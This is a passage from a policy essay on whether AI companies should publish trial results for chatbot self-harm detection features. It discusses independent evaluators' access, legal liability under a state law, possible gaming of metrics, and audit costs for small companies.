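AI companies have recently begun to give outsiders much closer access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have had access similar to employees' since October. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, including Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

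These evaluators could check parts of the publication record, such as whether the company assigned users at random, logged triggers in both groups and registered all its experiments. Transluce has relevant experience from its simulated conversations with people in distress. But studying what happens to users also requires clinicians, epidemiologists, ethics board approval and access to health records, and evaluators who mainly study models may have none of these.

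The agreements would also need to cover user outcomes explicitly. An evaluator who notices a badly designed trial of parental alerts can't do much if the agreement covers only the behaviour of new models. The simplest solution might be to add a specialist team from a university or public health agency, with the same right to publish. The team should not depend on the company for funding, and the company should not be able to end the team's access because of an unwelcome finding.

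### Objections to publishing

#### People could game the threshold

Publishing the threshold would do little to help a teenager avoid an alert, because users don't see their scores. Example phrases would help a teenager do this far more, but the record doesn't have to include any. The company could also give each score only as a distance from the threshold and publish it several months late.

Companies might also game the figures. If regulators judged a company by the share of true cases it caught, the company could raise that share by lowering its threshold for flagging. Also publishing the share of flags that were correct would expose this.

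#### Results could become evidence in court

Legal liability is a more serious objection. A family whose son died could use a published result to argue that the company knew its redirect didn't work. Under Adam's Law, prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. For a single violation affecting 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million if it was negligent and $150 million if it was intentional. Given these risks, a company's lawyers might reasonably prefer that nobody run the study.

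Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* compares this with the 1990s court case *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. The ruling left online services that moderated users' posts more exposed to lawsuits than services that didn't. Congress then passed Section 230, which let services moderate without taking on that liability. Techdirt supports Miers and Yeh's proposal for a similar shield for AI companies.

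A shield that broad would weaken the incentive to make chatbots safe, but a narrower one would be enough to encourage research. For example, a law could prevent plaintiffs from using the results of a registered, ethically reviewed study as proof of negligence, while still letting them use the chats, internal emails and all other evidence. The United States has a precedent in medicine, where a 2005 law legally protects much of the information that hospitals report to patient safety organisations in order to learn from errors.

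Under the narrower shield, some families would lose a piece of evidence that could help them, but without the shield that evidence may never exist. Secrecy doesn't reliably protect companies either, since TikTok's test results became public by mistake.

#### Companies that look for harm would seem worse

Suppose two chatbots are equally safe. One company follows its users and reports that 1,000 of the 20,000 people in its holdout had an emergency visit for self-harm. The other collects no such data. Newspapers would probably write about the first company, even though its figure covers only people who were in crisis and did not get the redirect.

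Legislators could reduce this penalty by requiring every large company to report the same outcomes and to write "not measured" for any it didn't study. Published comparisons should also focus on the difference between the two groups in each company's trial rather than on total harms, which depend mainly on how many users a product has and how much danger they were in to begin with.

#### Small companies couldn't afford it

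The American Innovators Network opposed the July version of Adam's Law, arguing that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. A coalition of business groups led by CalChamber warned in *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) that there aren't yet enough AI auditors and that audits could expose sensitive business information. The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from audits until 2032.

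Publishing definitions, versions and rollout dates would cost a company almost nothing. Measuring error rates costs more. Having two clinicians each spend two minutes on each of 5,000 messages would take about 333 hours, or roughly $33,000 at $100 an hour. Most small companies have too few users to run a trial of whether a feature reduces suicide attempts, whatever their budget.

A sensible rule would therefore require every company to publish the items that cost little to publish, but require experiments only from companies with enough users to get informative results. Smaller companies could join pooled trials or use helpline contact as their main outcome. Companion apps seldom gave crisis referrals in the tests described earlier, and many come from small companies, so exempting small companies entirely would leave out many of the products that most need checking.
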